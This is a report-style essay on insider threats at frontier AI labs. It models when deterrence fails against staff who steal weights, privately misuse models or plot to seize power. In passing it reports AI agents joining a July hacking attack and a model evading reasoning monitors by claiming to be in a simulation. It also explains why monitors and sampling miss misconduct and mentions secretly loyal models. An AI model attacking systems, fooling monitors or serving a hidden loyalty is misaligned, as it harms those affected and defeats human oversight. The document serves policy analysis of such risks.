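OpenAI voluntarily shut down the hacking test, on 25 July stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and tightened controls in ways that it said would slow research. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised computers and replace its credentials.

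Governments imposed or threatened the heaviest penalties. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the European Union's AI law exempts research, which might exclude tests like these.

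California acted just over four months after the break-in. The victim was known, and the culprit had already admitted responsibility. A prosecutor would have far less evidence if an executive had quietly misused a model inside the company.

### Breaches that leave no victim to complain

The July break-in was unusually easy to notice. It involved hundreds of agents, and Hugging Face's records of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. The agents also wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could read why they had joined. A human insider would act on a smaller scale and would not leave a written record of their reasons.

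Copying model weights is probably the easiest of the quieter breaches to detect, because the files are very large and moving them can set off an alarm like the one AISI's monitoring raised. But copying leaves the original in place, so a lab whose monitoring fails may never learn that someone else has its model, whereas a diamond dealer eventually notices an empty envelope. A lab that does find out has a strong reason to dismiss or sue the thief, but also a reason to keep the theft from investors, customers and rivals.

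Private use of an unreleased model is harder to spot because it can look like ordinary work. If an executive uses one to plan investments or gather damaging information about a critic, the model sends nothing outside the company, and the questions may resemble legitimate research. The model may also be open to only a few colleagues. OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the research model behind most of the July attack.

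Staff also use models so much that a few improper sessions would be easy to miss. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers using AI agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. Suppose a lab has 10 million sessions, of which 10 are improper. A monitor that catches 90% of improper sessions and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones would flag about 100,000 sessions, of which nine would be improper. Reviewers would have to read about 11,000 legitimate sessions, on average, to find each improper one.

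Anthropic had a milder version of this problem in its search. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, which the company then reviewed with Claude. It was looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which are much easier to define than a selfish purpose. A lab could reduce the work by concentrating on its most powerful models and the people with the widest access, but someone would have to be willing to read the chief executive's sessions.

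A monitor can also miss misconduct when there is a plausible excuse for it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed its most worrying incident, because they treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. An engineer who describes private work as a safety test might get past a reviewer in a similar way.

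That excuse would be especially useful to someone who weakens a safeguard. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had legitimate reasons in July to run models without some of their usual protections, and AISI calls the practice common. A colleague who sees a model running this way cannot tell whether anyone has broken a rule without seeing who approved the test, for what purpose and until when. A rival would need the same information and has no way to get it.

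### What outsiders can check

Toner argued after the break-in that the public needs to see how companies use AI internally, as well as how they test products before release. OpenAI's September report on its researchers' use of agents gives some of this information. It describes how their work is changing and concludes that the company has built the equivalent of a research intern. But OpenAI did the measuring itself, and readers cannot tell from overall usage figures whether anyone used a model for an improper purpose.

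An investigator inside the company can learn much more. Anthropic's agreement with METR improves on OpenAI's. It lasts eight weeks at first and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. Such clear permission might have prevented some of the later dispute over what OpenAI's staff could tell METR.

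Both investigations nevertheless began after a company had acknowledged a problem. A lab won't invite METR to examine misuse that nobody has noticed, and an executive responsible for the misuse may be able to block the invitation. Labs could let outsiders choose a random sample of sessions and approvals to inspect each month, including those of senior staff. Even a small sample might deter frequent misuse. If inspectors check 1% of an executive's sessions and recognise misuse when they see it, they have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one of 100 improper sessions, but only a 1% chance of catching an executive who misused the system once.

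### What the law protects a witness for saying

When a breach is rare, much depends on whether a colleague who sees it reports it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, legally protects some lab employees who do. The act also requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders, and how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally. A developer that breaks its own published policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so some insider controls are no longer purely voluntary.

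The act bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report problems internally and regularly brief their officers and directors on the reports. They need not brief anyone accused in a report, which matters if the accused person runs the company.

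These protections have large gaps. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who sees a colleague misuse a model may not qualify. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An executive who uses an unreleased model to profit in the stock market probably creates no such risk. A separate California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking, but a breach of an unpublished company rule may not break any law.

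Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A lab that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt may therefore have no duty to report it under this provision.

The act also limits whom an employee can safely tell. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act on them, but does not give the same protection to an engineer who warns a friend at another lab, an outside evaluator or a journalist. Cotton merchants could boycott a defaulter because news of an unpaid award reached the whole trade. But a lab employee who follows the safest legal route may alert a prosecutor to misuse without any rival or future employer hearing about it.

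## When one breach is worth more than a career

Even if every lab heard about a breach, the threat of exclusion would deter it only if the offender would lose more by being excluded than they would gain from the breach. Diamond brokers sometimes hold stones worth more than a lifetime of commissions, and Richman found that fear for their business reputation could not explain their honesty. An insider at an AI lab may have access to something worth far more than those stones.

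### What an employee could lose

Suppose a senior researcher earns $10 million a year more at a frontier lab than they could earn anywhere else, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Next year's extra $10 million is worth $9 million today, the following year's $8.1 million, and so on. The extra pay from all future years is worth 0.9 × $10 million / (1 − 0.9), or $90 million today. If colleagues were certain to find out about a breach and no lab would ever hire the researcher again, the threat of losing this pay would deter any breach worth up to $90 million.

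In practice neither is certain. If colleagues have a 50% chance of finding out and the researcher would then lose half of those future earnings, *p* and *s* are both 0.5. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × $90 million, or $22.5 million.

Suppose the researcher expects only three more years of valuable work, perhaps because AI will then do the job better. Those years are worth $9 million, $8.1 million and $7.3 million today, or about $24.4 million in total. A quarter of that is about $6.1 million. The threat is nearly three quarters weaker than before, although the rules, the monitoring and the other labs' attitudes haven't changed.

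Few employees have $10 million a year at stake, though pay packages for the very best researchers have been much larger. Many employees also own valuable shares. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) cites a chart by the financier Steven Rattner showing that Anthropic's founders and employees, about 5,300 people, held $433 billion of its stock when it began trading on 19 November. That averages about $82 million each, though a typical employee's stake could be very different.

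A boycott by other labs would not take those shares away. Someone with $82 million may not much fear losing a salary, but may also find a bribe less tempting. The shares also give their owner a reason to protect the company, since a scandal that cut its value by 10% would cost that person about $8 million. That incentive weakens once employees can sell their shares.

### What an insider could gain

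The stolen weights of a frontier model have no public price. The nearest evidence is the price of stolen access. *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, reports that Google's researchers found criminals selling access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models at discounts of up to 97%, at which a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a new login if the lab bans the first.

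A model's weights should be worth far more than a login, because a buyer could run the model without the lab watching and remove its safeguards. Running it would take a lot of computing power, so the most likely buyers are governments and large companies. Criminals might also get enough computing power, since IT之家 also describes groups that break into companies' cloud servers to run their own AI models.

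Suppose a buyer would pay $50 million, which is only a guess but falls between the two thresholds above. Certain detection and complete exclusion would deter the sale, but a 50% chance of losing half a career would not. Criminal law adds the threat of prison, unless the thief can move to a country that will not extradite them.

An insider might also hope to share control of a technology powerful enough to overwhelm any opposition. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could do much of that work instead. A leader could replace people who might refuse an order with AI systems that obey. An insider could secretly train a model to serve one person's interests, and later versions might inherit that loyalty. A few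 people could also keep the most dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, to themselves. Davidson discusses the report in a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 46).

The report explains how a small group might seize power, but not how likely that is. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a later essay that Forethought's newsletter also carried, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. The essay describes its inputs as gut estimates and its ranges as wide, so these numbers are useful mainly for comparing routes.

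*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden sabotage of AI models, rates insider threats at AI developers as moderately likely. It warns that executives may face unprecedented temptation if capabilities suddenly jump. They also face weaker checks than ordinary staff, because they can often override security controls and find an excuse for unusual access. The report cites the frauds at Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen as analogies, which show that executives with little oversight can deceive people for years. However, none of those frauds offered the culprits power over the authorities who eventually punished them.

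A rough calculation shows why even a remote chance of control could matter. Suppose an executive values success at $100 billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance of success is then worth $100 million, more than the researcher's whole career. The calculation probably exaggerates the temptation for someone who only wants money, because few people would enjoy $100 billion a thousand times as much as $100 million. It may understate the temptation for someone who wants to decide how the technology changes the world.

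### When success cancels the penalty

The inequality assumes that the group can still punish the offender after the breach. A diamond thief can escape from the other dealers, but someone who used AI to seize power could both escape punishment and end up governing the group that would have imposed it.

To allow for this, let *q* be the chance that the plot succeeds, and let *G* be the value of success. Suppose the group can punish the offender only if the plot fails. A self-interested person then stays honest if

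qG ≤ (1 − q) · p · s · δv / (1 − δ)

Deterrence is strongest if the researcher would certainly lose all $90 million after a failed attempt. If the plot has a 10% chance of success, the expected loss is 90% of $90 million, or $81 million, which deters the researcher only if success is worth no more than $810 million. If the chance of success rises to 50%, that limit falls to $90 million. Threatening a longer boycott cannot help much, since the researcher has only one career to lose. Controls that make the plot less likely to succeed, such as requiring a second person's approval to copy weights, both reduce the expected gain and increase the expected loss.

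An engineer who sells model weights to a foreign government might escape by moving there, where American labs' opinions would matter little. A leader who gained control of a decisive technology could stay, because colleagues and rivals who might have joined a boycott would now depend on that leader for their jobs and possibly their safety. They would also have a reason to change sides as soon as they thought the leader would succeed.

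### How forecasts shorten the future

An insider's discount factor depends partly on when they expect AI to make their work obsolete, and informed people disagree widely about when that will happen. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

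*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a November discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

They disagree mainly about whether AI can rapidly improve itself without more computing power. Kokotajlo thinks it probably can once it has fully automated AI research, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Erdil thinks the evidence so far is too weak to be confident of such a feedback loop.

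The table applies these forecasts to the researcher with $10 million a year at stake. It assumes that the career loses its value when the forecast comes true, and that the discount factor would otherwise be 0.9. A 50% chance of full automation by 2040 is equivalent to a chance of about 5% each year, and a 50% chance of AI surpassing every expert before 2029 is equivalent to about 29% each year.

| What the researcher expects | Largest gain deterred if *p* = *s* = 1 | Largest gain deterred if *p* = *s* = 0.5 |
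|---|---|---|
| **No end to valuable work** | $90 million | $22.5 million |
| **Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation** | $59 million | $14.7 million |
| **Patel's forecast, with work losing its value after three years** | $24 million | $6.1 million |
| **Kokotajlo's forecast, taken as exactly 50% before 2029** | $18 million | $4.4 million |

Beliefs can also change much faster than a lab's rules. If a researcher who expected eight more years of work came to expect only three, the value of that future work would fall from about $51 million to $24 million. Patel's expectations shifted by roughly that much within a few months.

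These figures illustrate how the incentive to stay honest could weaken, but they aren't evidence that people with short forecasts break more rules. The assumption that careers lose all their value may also be too gloomy, because labs might still pay people to supervise AI. Pay could even rise if researchers' last years of work became especially valuable, but the pay at stake would have to reach about $37 million a year to bring the three-year total back up to $90 million.

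A belief that powerful AI is near can also make a breach look more rewarding. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of the view of Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, that unless development slows, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. An insider who agreed would expect to have fewer years of career to protect and much more to gain from a breach. A whaling captain who thought his industry was dying expected no such gain. The forecast could have this effect even if it were wrong, as long as the insider believed it.

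### A lab that expects to win

The same reasoning applies to a company. In the earlier example, a lab could gain about $77 million by skipping insider controls, but if its rivals found out, it would lose their cooperation, worth $50 million a year. Suppose the lab now expects to need those rivals for only two more years. With the same discount factor of 0.8, their cooperation is worth $40 million for the first year and $32 million for the second, or $72 million in all. That is less than the gain from skipping the controls, so the lab would skip them even if it knew its rivals would find out.

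A lab that expected to fall hopelessly behind would have just as little to protect, like a cotton merchant on the edge of bankruptcy.

It is uncertain whether any lab could win outright. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, describes the two companies as on track to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years. They earn more from each chip, so they can outbid other buyers. If this happens, other labs will have less to withhold from either company. Anthropic and OpenAI could still punish each other, but this would be bilateral punishment rather than a boycott by a group.

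The winner would also have to deal with its own government. nonplus gives company leaders acting alone a fairly low chance, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. That is a good reason to doubt that a lab could take over by itself, but it doesn't show that labs can police each other, because the state is what would stop the lab. One of the essay's two largest risks is that a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company, which would make the government part of the plot.

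### Short leads

A small group would find it much harder to seize power if many others had models almost as good. The leading labs' models are now close in capability. When Anthropic delayed its next model, Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Stolen weights are worth less when a lab's lead over its rivals is short. A buyer who expects another lab to release a similar model by spring has less reason to pay $50 million for them in December, unless the buyer badly needs a few months' advantage or a model that no lab is monitoring. A short lead also means a plotter would have to act quickly, before others could use comparable models to defend themselves.

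This reply is strong today, but it has limits. An insider might use a model that nobody outside the lab has seen, so rivals could not tell how far behind they were. If progress sped up, the same lead in months could also become a much larger lead in ability. Erdil doubts a scenario of something like ten years of progress in six months, but at that pace a three-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. Patel cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. That speedup is far short of the twentyfold increase in the scenario Erdil doubts.

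### Accomplices

Most attempts to take control of a lab or a country would need other people to run the computers, approve unusual requests or ignore an alarm, and any of them could refuse or report the plot. If a plot needs ten accomplices and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, it has about a 35% chance of staying secret.

The last-round problem can also break up a conspiracy, because the plotters would have trouble trusting each other. Richman notes that people who trade in illegal goods have to rely on private enforcement, because courts will not uphold their contracts. A leader who promised an accomplice 5% of the proceeds would have little reason to pay once the accomplice was no longer useful. An accomplice who realized this would value the promise at much less than 5%, and might do better by reporting the leader.

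Some breaches don't need accomplices. An engineer with access to the weights might be able to copy them alone. Plotters who do need help can choose people who share their aims, which makes a report less likely than the calculation suggests.

AI could also replace some accomplices. Patel reports Anthropic's estimate that by August Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. That figure covers legitimate research, but it shows how quickly a lab can hand over work that used to require people. If AI reduced the ten accomplices in the example to three, the chance of keeping the plot secret would rise from 35% to 73%.

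A well-trained model might refuse to help an insider with a plot, as a conscientious colleague would. The insider would therefore want a version without safety training, or one with a secret loyalty. Rules about who can create and run such versions are especially valuable because they force plotters to keep relying on people.

### Conscience and loyalty

The inequality describes someone who would commit any profitable breach, but most people would not. When Richman asked a New York diamond cutter why he did not take the stones in front of him, the cutter replied, "Where would I go?" He did not want a life away from his religious community, however rich he might be.

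Lab staff do not share a community of that kind, but many care about more than pay. The researchers who challenged their own employers in what Curi calls a "grassroots rebellion" risked damaging their careers. At Theranos, the American blood-testing company, conscience also led two young employees, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, to help expose and end the fraud despite pressure from the company's lawyers. By then, patients had received unreliable test results.

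Conscience and loyalty can lead people to break the rules. An executive who believes a reckless rival or a hostile government is about to gain control of powerful AI may see a secret breach as a duty. Employees who trust that executive may help for the same reason.

A lab also has to worry about its least scrupulous employee rather than its average one. It cannot easily tell who would steal the weights, but it can limit how many people can copy them. Suppose one person in a thousand would steal them if given the chance. If 500 people can copy the weights, there is a 39% chance that at least one would steal them, compared with 2% if only 20 can.

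### Harm to people outside the labs

An insider's expected loss does not depend on how much a breach harms other people. Suppose a researcher's expected penalty is $6.1 million, as in the three-year example, and a breach would do $10 billion of damage to the public. The penalty deters the researcher if the breach is worth $5 million to them but not if it is worth $7 million, although the damage is the same in both cases. Even losing the whole $90 million career would cost the researcher less than 1% of that damage.

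Other labs have some reason to care about a disaster, because it could bring all of them lawsuits, strict new laws and lost customers. But they would weigh only their own losses. If a disaster cost the industry $100 billion and everyone else $900 billion, they would spend far too little on preventing it. Whalers similarly ignored the people who might have hunted the same whales decades later.

Colleagues find it even harder to judge a breach that is very unlikely to cause harm but could cause a great deal. If a breach has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, it costs the public $1 billion on average. But 999 times out of a thousand no damage occurs, and colleagues who judge by results will see nothing to punish.
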